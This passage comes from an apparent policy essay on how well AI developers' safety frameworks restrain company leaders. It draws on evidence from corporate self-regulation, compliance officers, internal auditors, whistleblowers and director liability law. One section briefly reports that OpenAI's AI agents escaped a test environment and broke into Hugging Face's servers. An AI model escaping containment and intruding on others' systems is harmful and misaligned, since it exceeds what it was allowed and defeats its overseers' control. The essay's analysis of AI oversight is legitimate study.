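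A likely reason is that the auditors checked procedures rather than emissions. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in an early draft of the emissions study, certification requires a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress, but does not require any particular level of emissions. Anthropic's outside review of its procedures has the same limitation.

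Audits of this kind may sometimes be useful. The association modeled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The same draft cites two relatively careful studies in which plants certified under that standard cut pollution more than other plants, and another that found no link between certification and lower emissions. Companies volunteer for ISO 14001, so it may attract those that already intend to improve, whereas the chemical association imposed audits on all members, willing or not.

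### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

Responsible Care does seem to have changed how companies ran their plants in one respect, accident prevention, before outside audits began. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. In their main estimate, membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

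Safer companies might have been more likely to join. To account for this, the researchers used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which made some companies more likely to join but, they assume, did not directly affect accidents. That assumption is open to doubt, because companies under pressure from regulators may run their plants more carefully in general. When the researchers instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The program probably reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

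The contrast with pollution makes sense because accidents harm the company itself, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. An accident can destroy a company's equipment, injure its workers and stop production. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Advice on preventing accidents therefore helped companies do what they already had good reason to do.

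Developers have a commercial reason to keep some of the promises in their safety frameworks. Protecting a model from theft, for example, protects the developer's most valuable property. But a promise to hold back a finished model is more like a promise to reduce emissions, because the company bears the cost and most of the benefit goes to outsiders.

### Emissions targets that disappeared

Many companies have since made more precise promises about greenhouse gases. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had disclosed a climate target by 2025. A target with a percentage and a date is much easier to check than "ongoing reduction", provided the company keeps reporting.

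Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, checked whether companies met their emissions targets for 2020. They used companies' answers to surveys by CDP, an organization that collects climate data from businesses. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it buys. Of 1,041 companies, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) kept answering the surveys but stopped reporting on their targets before the final results were due, without having met them.

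In 2020, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the climate target it had set for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then the airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Some companies dropped targets they would have met. Where the target was for total emissions, Jiang and colleagues used the company's published figures to work out the result, and found that 63% of these companies would have missed the target and 37% would have met it. Some had moved on to a more ambitious goal. The researchers could tell the two groups apart only because the companies still published their emissions. Outsiders usually have no such figures when a developer amends its safety framework.

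The 61% success rate is encouraging, but it does not show how much the targets changed companies' behavior, because Jiang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies without targets. The average target required an emissions cut of about 24%, and some companies may have promised what they already expected to achieve. Companies also reported their own results, although those that said they had met their targets had cut emissions more than those that admitted missing them.

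Companies faced almost no consequences for missing a target. The researchers found media coverage of only three of the 88 failures and none of the dropped targets. Share prices, environmental ratings, the tone of media coverage and the number of shareholder proposals on the environment did not change significantly. Yet when companies had first announced these targets, their ratings and media coverage had improved.

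The media reported three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Of the 78 companies that missed a target and whose reports the researchers found, only 26 admitted it. After articles with the failure in the headline, FedEx's shares fell about 4% and Kraft Heinz's about 6% over roughly two weeks, relative to what the researchers would have expected. With only two cases, this may be a coincidence. If it is not, investors punished companies for being honest, which gives others a reason not to admit their failures.

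Some forms of outside attention seem to help. Companies that received more media coverage about greenhouse gases met their targets more often and dropped fewer of them. But in countries that had carbon pricing or required environmental disclosure, companies met fewer targets and dropped more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pressure may make an open failure more damaging, so companies prefer to drop the target quietly. Manne described the same kind of substitution for waivers. Alternatively, companies in less regulated countries may be claiming successes they did not achieve.

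### A pledge that few boards voted on

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of leaders of large American companies. The statement committed them to run their companies for the benefit of workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Many commentators called it a historic change.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, contacted 173 companies that had joined the statement and asked who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board. Most companies did not reply, but a company whose board had voted for the statement would have had little reason to hide it. Boards normally vote on major changes of strategy, so Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the chief executives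 did not expect to change much.

The companies' later documents support this. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, read more than 600 documents from 128 American public companies that had signed. Within two years, 105 of them had updated their governance guidelines, which set out the principles the board follows. Only nine changed the passage on the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that puts shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders and no one else.

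Some shareholders tried to hold 26 companies to the pledge by submitting proposals on how to put it into practice. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most replied that signing had not required any change. They may have sincerely believed that they already treated everyone well, as two companies in the earlier survey indicated, but a pledge that required no change could not restrain the people who signed it.

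Documents are an imperfect guide to conduct, and researchers who studied conduct disagree. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found no evidence that signatories put the values they endorsed into practice before or after signing. Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Signatories' ratings for treatment of employees and communities were also already high and improved more than other companies' ratings in later years.

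Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing the statement is evidence that a chief executive is sincere, because an insincere one is more likely to act against it later and be shamed. The argument is plausible, but their evidence is modest. Jiang and colleagues found that companies' environmental ratings rose when they announced targets and did not fall when they missed them, so a better rating may partly reflect better promises rather than better performance. Companies' departures from Russia are stronger evidence because leaving could be expensive, though famous companies may also have faced more pressure to leave.

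Even if Dammann and Lawrence are right, the statement shows what chief executives believe but does not stop them from changing their minds. A safety framework could similarly be a useful sign that a developer's current leaders take the risks seriously. It would be less useful after a change of leadership, or once caution became much more expensive than the leaders had expected.

### When companies keep such promises

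The nuclear industry's experience suggests what Responsible Care lacked. American nuclear operators formed their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. It also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between them, so careful operators were less likely to be undercut by careless ones. There are also few AI developers, but they compete hard with one another.

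Customers can sometimes enforce a company's promises in place of a regulator. Rajgopal, in a Columbia Business School article, considers them the best remaining way to do so and cites the boycotts of Nike over child labor. Lenders could also enforce promises, since some loans carry a higher interest rate if the borrower misses an environmental target, but none of these studies tested that. Both methods require that outsiders can see the result and that someone with money at stake wants the promise kept.

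The table applies the four transfer questions to these promises. The bound person in each case is the company's leadership.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Emissions target for 2020 | Business Roundtable statement | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone above the bound person want the rule kept? | The trade association, which expelled no one | Nobody inside the company | Seldom; few boards voted on it | Nobody inside the company |
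| Does a breach hurt or help the firm? | Accidents hurt; pollution often saves money | Often saves money | Often saves money | Helps at first |
| Can the bound person change the rule? | Not alone, but it sets its own goals | Yes | Hardly needs to, because the wording is so vague | Yes |
| Can others see a breach? | Yes, for emissions | Yes, if the company keeps reporting | Rarely | Only in part |

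The emissions targets match a safety framework most closely in who can enforce and change the promise. They are easier to check than a safety framework, yet nearly a third of companies let them lapse without reporting a result. This fits the evidence on Section 406, where companies rarely announced an exception if they could avoid needing one. Codes have a small average benefit among ordinary employees, who answer to superiors, but Responsible Care, which no one enforced, had no measurable benefit for pollution.

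Responsible Care also gives reason for caution about the hopeful result from Davidson and Stevens's game, in which managers who certified a code returned much more money. Chemical executives signed their companies' assessments every year, yet their plants did not become cleaner faster than other companies' plants. But the executives signed a report on management practices and sent it to their trade association, whereas the students who played managers in the game made their promise to the person who would lose if they broke it. Signing would probably achieve little at an AI company unless the chief executive vouched for specific facts in a document the public could read.

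All of this evidence comes from promises that researchers could check repeatedly. A company's emissions change every year, and a company that narrowly misses its target has still prevented some of the harm. A promise to halt a dangerous release may apply only once, and the company cannot partly keep it. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because they are too rare to reveal much about a single company, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used records from nearly 3,000 plants over 14 years to estimate the program's effect. The few AI developers with safety frameworks have only a short record on voluntary commitments. A developer could follow its framework for years without any of its models coming near a threshold, and outsiders would learn little about what it would do if a halt became expensive.

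## Compliance officers, auditors and staff as checks on their superiors

The leaders who let their climate targets lapse had no superior inside the company to stop them, but subordinates and colleagues can sometimes restrain leaders. A compliance officer can object to a plan, an internal auditor can tell the board that executives ignored a rule, and employees can report what they saw or threaten to leave. But most of them work for the people they would have to oppose, so how well these checks work depends largely on what happens to them afterward.

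### Compliance officers who work for the executives they monitor

In May 2013, the American research institute RAND invited 20 directors, executives, compliance officers, officials and academics to Washington to discuss why compliance programs so often fail to reach top executives. RAND published the discussion and the papers written for it as *Culture, Compliance, and the C-Suite* (2013). The "C-suite" is the group of executives whose titles begin with "chief".

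Participants broadly agreed that companies aim their programs at everyone except senior executives. One participant, who had run compliance at a large corporation, once got a call from the chief executive's assistant asking whether the department could mark him as having completed ethics training he was too busy to take. The department refused. Michael Volkov, a lawyer who wrote one of the papers, said many companies rarely check whether their executives follow the rules because they count on them to set a good example for everyone else.

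A compliance officer is badly placed to check her superiors. She has the company's leaders behind her when she investigates a salesperson, but the chief executive may be the person who hired her, sets her budget and can dismiss her. Ruben Castillo, a federal judge who spoke at the symposium, described an extreme example from his own court. The chief executive of AbTox had hired a friend with a business degree in marketing as compliance officer. According to Castillo, he chose him because the friend had no experience in compliance and would be easy to manipulate. The friend did little or nothing about e-mails that described blatantly illegal conduct. Castillo sentenced the chief executive to ten years in prison and the compliance officer to six.

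A more common arrangement is to put compliance under the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Critics at the symposium thought this turned every ethical question into one about the risk of conviction. Volkov cites a 2009 survey in which nearly half of the companies had put their general counsel in charge of compliance. In a PwC survey, the share of compliance chiefs who reported to the general counsel fell from 41% to 35% in the year to 2012. The profession was also growing quickly, with one association of in-house ethics and compliance staff going from 19 members in 1992 to more than 1,200 twenty years later, according to Stucke (2014), in *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs*.

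The symposium's main remedy was to protect the compliance chief from retaliation by giving her a senior rank, enough resources and a direct line to the board. American prosecutors were already demanding something similar. When the bank HSBC settled a case over its weak controls on money laundering, it had to separate compliance from its legal department and promote the compliance chief to its top 50 executives. It also had to change its bonus rules so that senior managers who failed to meet compliance standards could lose their entire year-end bonus. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a company whose senior executives take part in a crime gets no credit for its compliance program unless the compliance chief reports directly to the board.

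Some participants also wanted boards to set up a separate compliance committee. One of them said only about 20% of American companies had one. A director objected that the full board should keep the main responsibility.

These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly cases and professional judgment. The surveys show whom compliance chiefs report to, but not whether executives behave better when they are independent of management. Comparing companies would be a hard way to find out, because HSBC adopted its new structure after prosecutors had caught it breaking the law, and companies with an independent compliance chief may well have worse records than others for the same reason.

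### Warnings that reached the board

Paul Moore, who was in charge of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told the board's audit committee that the bank's sales culture was out of balance. The chief executive dismissed him shortly afterward. HBOS denied that the warning was the reason, and the order of events does not prove that it was. Scott Killingsworth, a lawyer who wrote a paper for RAND, calls the case a cautionary tale that nearly all compliance officers have heard.

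The bank failed in the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that its corporate lending division had grown because of a high-risk strategy rather than superior performance. This suggests that Moore's superiors needed people who would challenge how the bank was growing. It doesn't show that the bank would have survived if it had listened to him, since pushy selling and reckless lending are different problems.

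The case exposes a gap in the symposium's main remedy, a direct line from the compliance officer to the board. Moore could speak to directors, and he still lost his job. Such access keeps directors informed, but it protects the compliance officer only if the chief executive needs the board's consent to dismiss her. The Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and scholars that Killingsworth quotes, recommended that boards at least confirm the appointment of compliance, risk and audit chiefs. A similar rule for dismissals would address Moore's problem more directly.

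Moore was also objecting to the bank's strategy for making money. Directors who hear that the sales strategy is dangerous may have approved it themselves, and may prefer to believe the executive who reports good results. A safety officer who objects to the release of an AI model would probably meet the same reaction.

Boards can mishandle even a simple warning about personal conduct. When the chairman of the retailer Best Buy heard that the chief executive was having an affair with a subordinate, he confronted the chief executive, who denied it. The chairman then dropped the matter without telling the rest of the board, although company rules required him to tell them. Both men had to resign. Best Buy had a well-known ethics officer and an ethicist among its directors, but neither could act because the chairman had kept the allegation to himself.

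Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already has more authority than the symposium recommended, because the officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The officer can therefore object before a release rather than afterward. But an officer who approves a release cannot be an independent check on it. The directors receive a decision that both have approved, and they may never learn that one of them had doubts.

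According to Anthropic, an April 2026 amendment to the policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside management, request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief the trustees regularly. The trustees therefore have an alternative to relying on the two officers, although they have to suspect a problem before they will ask for a review.

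### Auditors inside the company

Many large companies keep the people who check decisions apart from the people who help make them. Schuett (2023) recommends that AI developers do the same in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. An internal audit team evaluates whether the company's risk management works. It is part of the company but independent of senior management, and it reports to the board, usually through the audit committee.

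Schuett bases his proposal on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make and sell the product. The second is specialists, such as compliance officers, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in the work it examines. At an AI developer, the first line would include the teams that train a model, and the second would include staff who assess its dangers. An internal auditor could then check whether those staff had finished the required tests before the chief executive approved the model's release.

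Schuett expects internal audit to uncover practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. He cites studies that link it to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Such studies cannot easily separate the effect of the auditors from that of the careful managers who wanted them. He acknowledges that senior management can capture the auditors, that audits slow down the work, and that an audit's success depends on whether the individual auditors can recognize a bad practice.

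In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe what such auditors might examine, distinguishing three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether safeguards block harmful answers | Quickly | High |
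| Systems | Access to unreleased models, monitoring, protection against theft | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve a release or override a control, and how concerns reach the board | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits are the most relevant to company leaders and also the cheapest. An auditor needs little technical knowledge to compare the date of an approval with the date of the test report it was supposed to rely on, but it is much harder to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

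Annual audits can also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company audited once a year could release three between audits. They also consider quarterly, continuous and one-off reviews. A review before each important release would be the most useful for restraining executives, but executives in a hurry would also resent it the most.

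As of the paper's publication in December 2025, the researchers saw little evidence that anyone was checking whether AI developers complied with their own safety frameworks. Developers mostly paid outsiders to test particular capabilities or to certify their information security. SaferAI likewise gave most developers a score of zero for internal audit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign someone to assess their risk management and report the results to the board, but it lets the company choose the assessor.

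Even a capable audit team would mainly help when executives keep things from the board. If the directors know that a safeguard is missing and vote for the release anyway, the auditors can only put their warning in writing. That has some value, since the directors cannot later say that nobody told them.

### Employees who report their superiors

Ordinary employees may notice what auditors miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more of them than either auditors or the SEC did. Most of the employees whose names became public said that their employer had dismissed them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Employees came forward more often in health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government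 recovers. The study covers only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

Killingsworth cites survey findings from the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit research group, that about half of the employees who saw misconduct did not report it if their company had a weak ethical culture and a weak compliance program. At companies where both were strong, only 3% did not report it. The difference probably overstates what a good program can achieve, because employees who trust their managers will both report more and describe the culture as stronger. Colleagues or direct supervisors also commit much of the misconduct in such surveys, and reporting a chief executive takes more courage than reporting them.

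In another survey in Killingsworth's paper, the Corporate Executive Board, a business research firm, tested seven influences on whether employees thought their company had a culture of integrity. The belief that the company responds quickly and consistently to proven misconduct mattered three times as much as the other six combined. Healy and Serafeim found that companies punish senior offenders more leniently. This leniency may therefore do harm beyond the individual cases, because employees who see it have less reason to report the next offense.

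Reporting a breach of a safety framework is harder than reporting a theft. Laws against retaliation mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaching the framework may not be illegal. Employees may also be unsure whether a breach has occurred, since people can honestly disagree about what phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" require.

Anthropic revised its policy on noncompliance reports and retaliation in February 2026 and published it in March. The new version adds reporting channels and lets employees inquire informally about a possible violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An informal route makes sense when rules are vague, because an employee can ask whether a test should have been run first without accusing anyone of skipping it. But it could also let a manager talk someone out of a justified complaint before anyone records it. Outsiders could judge the system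 better if Anthropic published how many inquiries and reports it received and how many led to a correction.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can also take their knowledge to outside experts. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

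OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company cited a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe the violations.

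Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers say he carefully removed sensitive details from anything he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time and deny being the source of a leak to the press.

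The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. A developer has good reason to punish employees who are careless with secrets, especially since safety frameworks promise to protect models from theft. A researcher who deals with an outside evaluator every day has many chances to share too much. It is also possible that OpenAI tolerated this kind of openness until it became inconvenient. The best evidence would be how the company treated other employees who had shared similar material, which an independent reviewer could examine without revealing any secrets to the public.

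The dismissals may make other employees more cautious whichever account is true. Korbak and colleagues write that conduct their coworkers considered normal a month earlier now seems to be grounds for sudden dismissal, so nobody knows what is allowed. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and OpenAI's public statement did not clarify the rule. Vague wording allowed company leaders to avoid breaking their own codes under Section 406, but a vague confidentiality rule makes staff easier to punish, because their superiors decide afterward whether they broke it.

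The three addressed their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group. The group's members might sympathize with the researchers, but they owe their seats to OpenAI's leadership and are in a weak position to challenge a dismissal it supports.

This case is relevant to enforcing OpenAI's safety framework because outside evaluators depend on what people inside the company are willing to tell them. However, neither side's account involves a breach of the framework, so the case is not an example of employees trying and failing to enforce it.

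### How much leverage AI researchers have

AI safety researchers may nonetheless be harder to intimidate than most compliance staff. They have rare skills and can move between developers, governments and independent evaluators. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni helped found the evaluator Apollo Research. The Group of Thirty thought a bank's chief risk officer should be willing to resign if the bank ignored her judgment on a major issue, which is easier for someone who expects several job offers.

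Researchers also produce the test results a company needs to release a model under its framework. If most of a testing team refused to sign a misleading report, executives would have to delay the release, find someone else to write the report, or openly go ahead without it. A bank can usually replace a compliance officer more easily.

This leverage is much greater when many employees act together. OpenAI could dismiss three researchers and carry on, but it could hardly dismiss the 394 employees who, according to Korbak and colleagues, signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would leave over a release.

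Staff may also use their leverage to support the chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he was reinstated, and he returned within days. This is the clearest demonstration so far of AI staff's collective power, and they used that power to overrule the board that was supposed to supervise him. Many may have sincerely thought the board had acted badly, but they also held equity that could lose value if the company collapsed.

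Equity is the main reason to doubt that employees will resist a profitable release. An employee with a large stake in the company loses money if a competitor gets ahead, as directors and investors do. Killingsworth mentions a 2012 survey in which employees of public companies who checked the share price every day were more than twice as likely to feel pressure to compromise their standards as employees of private companies. People under pressure may check the price more often, so the survey is only suggestive. Equity can also make a few early employees rich enough to resign without worrying about money, but their newer colleagues may still be waiting for their shares.

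Confidentiality rules also weaken the threat to resign. An employee who leaves in protest can usually say that she disagreed with the company, but not which test result alarmed her, so outsiders have to guess whether she saw something dangerous or lost an ordinary argument. A refusal to sign was a useful warning in Davidson and Stevens's game because the investor knew what the manager had refused to promise.

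OpenAI's exit agreements once threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. After the news site Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Until then, former employees had to decide whether to speak without knowing whether the company would carry out the threat.

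Resigning can also weaken later pressure on leaders, because the people who leave over safety are the ones most likely to have objected to the next release. A company that gradually loses them may end up with a staff that agrees with its leaders. Researchers can avoid this by staying and jointly refusing particular tasks, but that works only until AI models can do those tasks.

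## What the law can hold directors and executives to

A board has to obey a court, even if it ignores its auditors and replaces its researchers. But courts enforce legal duties, and a company's published promises about its conduct often don't create any.

HP's shareholders sued after Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive over breaches of the company's standards of business conduct. They claimed that HP had defrauded investors by praising its own ethics while its leader ignored the rules. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them in *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017). The judges considered the code aspirational, meaning that it described how HP wanted its people to behave and did not guarantee that they would. They also noted that federal rules press companies to publish their codes. A company would face less legal risk without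 a code if every violation made the code a fraud on investors.

The ruling protects vague promises better than specific ones. In 2018 a federal judge in New York let investors pursue a similar claim against the jeweler Signet, which had cited its policies to reassure them after employees alleged widespread sexual harassment. Signet later settled the whole case, which also concerned its lending, for $240 million. An AI developer that declares its commitment to safety is in much the same position as HP. But if it tells investors that it finished a particular test before a release when it did not, it has made a false statement of fact. Even then, securities law compensates only investors who lost money because of the lie, not people the model harmed.

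The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as deception if the promise was likely to affect what they did, and it has acted against many companies that violated their own privacy policies. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The commission could in principle treat a safety framework the same way, but it would have to show that the framework mattered to customers, most of whom have probably never read one.

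### The oversight duty in Delaware

Most large AI developers are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe the company. A shareholder who thinks the directors have harmed the company can sue on its behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, the shareholder must first show that the directors cannot judge the matter fairly, for example because they would probably be liable themselves.

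The oversight duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He also called a director's failure to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a case.

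In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach their duty of oversight if they utterly fail to create a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Both require bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The directors in that case won because they had set up a reasonable system, even though their bank had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. The court also treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. Many companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but The D&O Diary's *AI governance is a fiduciary duty* (2026) explains that these clauses cannot waive the duty of loyalty.

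The main limit on the duty comes from a 2009 case about Citigroup. Shareholders said the directors had ignored warnings about the mortgage market while the bank built up investments that cost it tens of billions of dollars. The court dismissed the oversight claims. Directors must watch for fraud and lawbreaking inside the company, but the judge would not hold them liable for misjudging the risk of a lawful investment. Taking business risks is a large part of what shareholders appoint directors to do. The one claim that survived concerned a $68 million package for the departing chief executive.

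A more recent case involved harm to outsiders, which a dangerous AI model could also cause. Hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds in 2020 and used its updates to reach thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity and lost because they offered no specific facts showing bad faith. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an essay on boards and self-improving AI, concludes from the case that Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless they broke the law or ignored warnings in bad faith.

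Shareholders have had more success in court when the company was subject to safety regulations and its board paid no attention to safety. Three people died in 2015 after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Managers had received troubling test results that did not reach the directors. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that only makes ice cream, so the directors themselves needed a way to monitor it.

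Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. In 2021 the court found it plausible that they had breached the duty in both ways. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and after the first crash the directors had treated it largely as a public relations problem. They settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

The case of Clovis Oncology, a drug company, is closer to a breach of a safety framework because it concerned a testing protocol. The protocol for Clovis's trial of a cancer drug allowed it to count only confirmed responses to treatment. Shareholders alleged that managers had also counted unconfirmed responses and that the board had ignored signs of this. In 2019 the court let the suit proceed. The protocol mattered legally because the Food and Drug Administration regulated the trial and would decide whether to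 approve the drug. A company that ignores a testing protocol it wrote for its own use does not break a comparable rule.

Until 2023 it was unclear whether executives who do not sit on the board owed the same duty. In a case against David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, the court ruled that they do. An officer must watch for problems within his own field and report them upward, and the chief executive's field is the whole company. Shareholders accused Fairhurst of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and of committing some himself. A few weeks later the same judge dismissed the claim before trial. He found that the directors had responded adequately once they knew, so they were free to decide whether the company should sue Fairhurst.

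Under this ruling, a developer's head of safety probably has to tell the board about serious legal risks. An officer who has told the board has largely done his duty, whatever the board decides. If the chief executive breaks the developer's safety framework with the directors' approval, those same directors will normally decide whether the company sues him.

Very few oversight claims reach trial. In July 2025, an $8 billion suit by Meta's shareholders became perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to do so, according to the legal scholar Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The defendants settled on the second day of trial, reportedly for $190 million. The shareholders based their case on the 2012 privacy order against Facebook, so it concerned a promise that a regulator had already made binding.

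Leaders can also move the company out of Delaware if the shareholders agree. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, moved to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has let large companies block derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a threshold the company sets, up to 3% of the stock.

### When breaking a framework is a business decision

Delaware courts generally do not second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith without a personal conflict of interest. A board with a reporting system might read that a promised safeguard is not ready and vote to release the model anyway. If no law required the safeguard, that vote is a business judgment, and the company may well have profited from it. A shareholder would find it easier to sue a board that never asked about safety.

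*The Ungovernable Machine* is somewhat more hopeful. It suggests that a court might treat the safety and controllability of self-improving AI as mission critical for a company that depends on it, as food safety was for Blue Bell, though it acknowledges that no court has done so. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulation, while AI developers face much less. A suit would also have to show that the company lost money, so it would usually come after an accident.

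Once a law requires a company to follow its framework, a board vote to depart from it can be an act of bad faith instead of a business judgment. Delaware does not let directors knowingly break the law, even if the fine would be smaller than the profit. Judge Leo Strine gave the best-known statement of this rule, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," in a 2011 case about Massey Energy, whose coal mine had exploded the year before and killed 29 workers. Shareholders accused the company's leaders of treating safety law as an obstacle to production. To hold directors liable for such a vote, shareholders still have to learn of it and sue.

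### Laws that make a framework binding

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to do this. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, review it every year, and follow it. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the state's attorney general enforces this. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether the company is complying.

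The law requires a developer to describe its capability thresholds and safeguards but lets the developer choose them, so it sets no minimum standard of safety. The developer may also change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The justification requirement goes further than Section 406, which requires companies to disclose amendments to their ethics codes but not to explain them. But a developer could still loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change afterward, all within those 30 days. According to *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, earlier proposals in California would have required outside audits, but the legislature left them out.

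The maximum penalty is tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is roughly $1 million every eight minutes. Anthropic had an operating loss that quarter, but no developer of this size would delay an important release to avoid such a fine. However, the state could count several violations, and a public accusation by the attorney general might cost more in lost customers than the penalty.

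*Purpose-Driven Compliance* (Martinez, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that modest penalties change companies' behavior much. Martinez observes that companies build compliance programs mostly in areas where regulators have been active, such as bribery and money laundering, and that large companies still offend repeatedly. Some parent companies have as many as 225 cases with penalties of at least $1 million each. Such companies may treat fines as an ordinary expense. California has made it illegal to knowingly breach the framework, and this may matter more to an AI developer's directors than the fines do, because it exposes them to a claim like the one against Massey's leaders.

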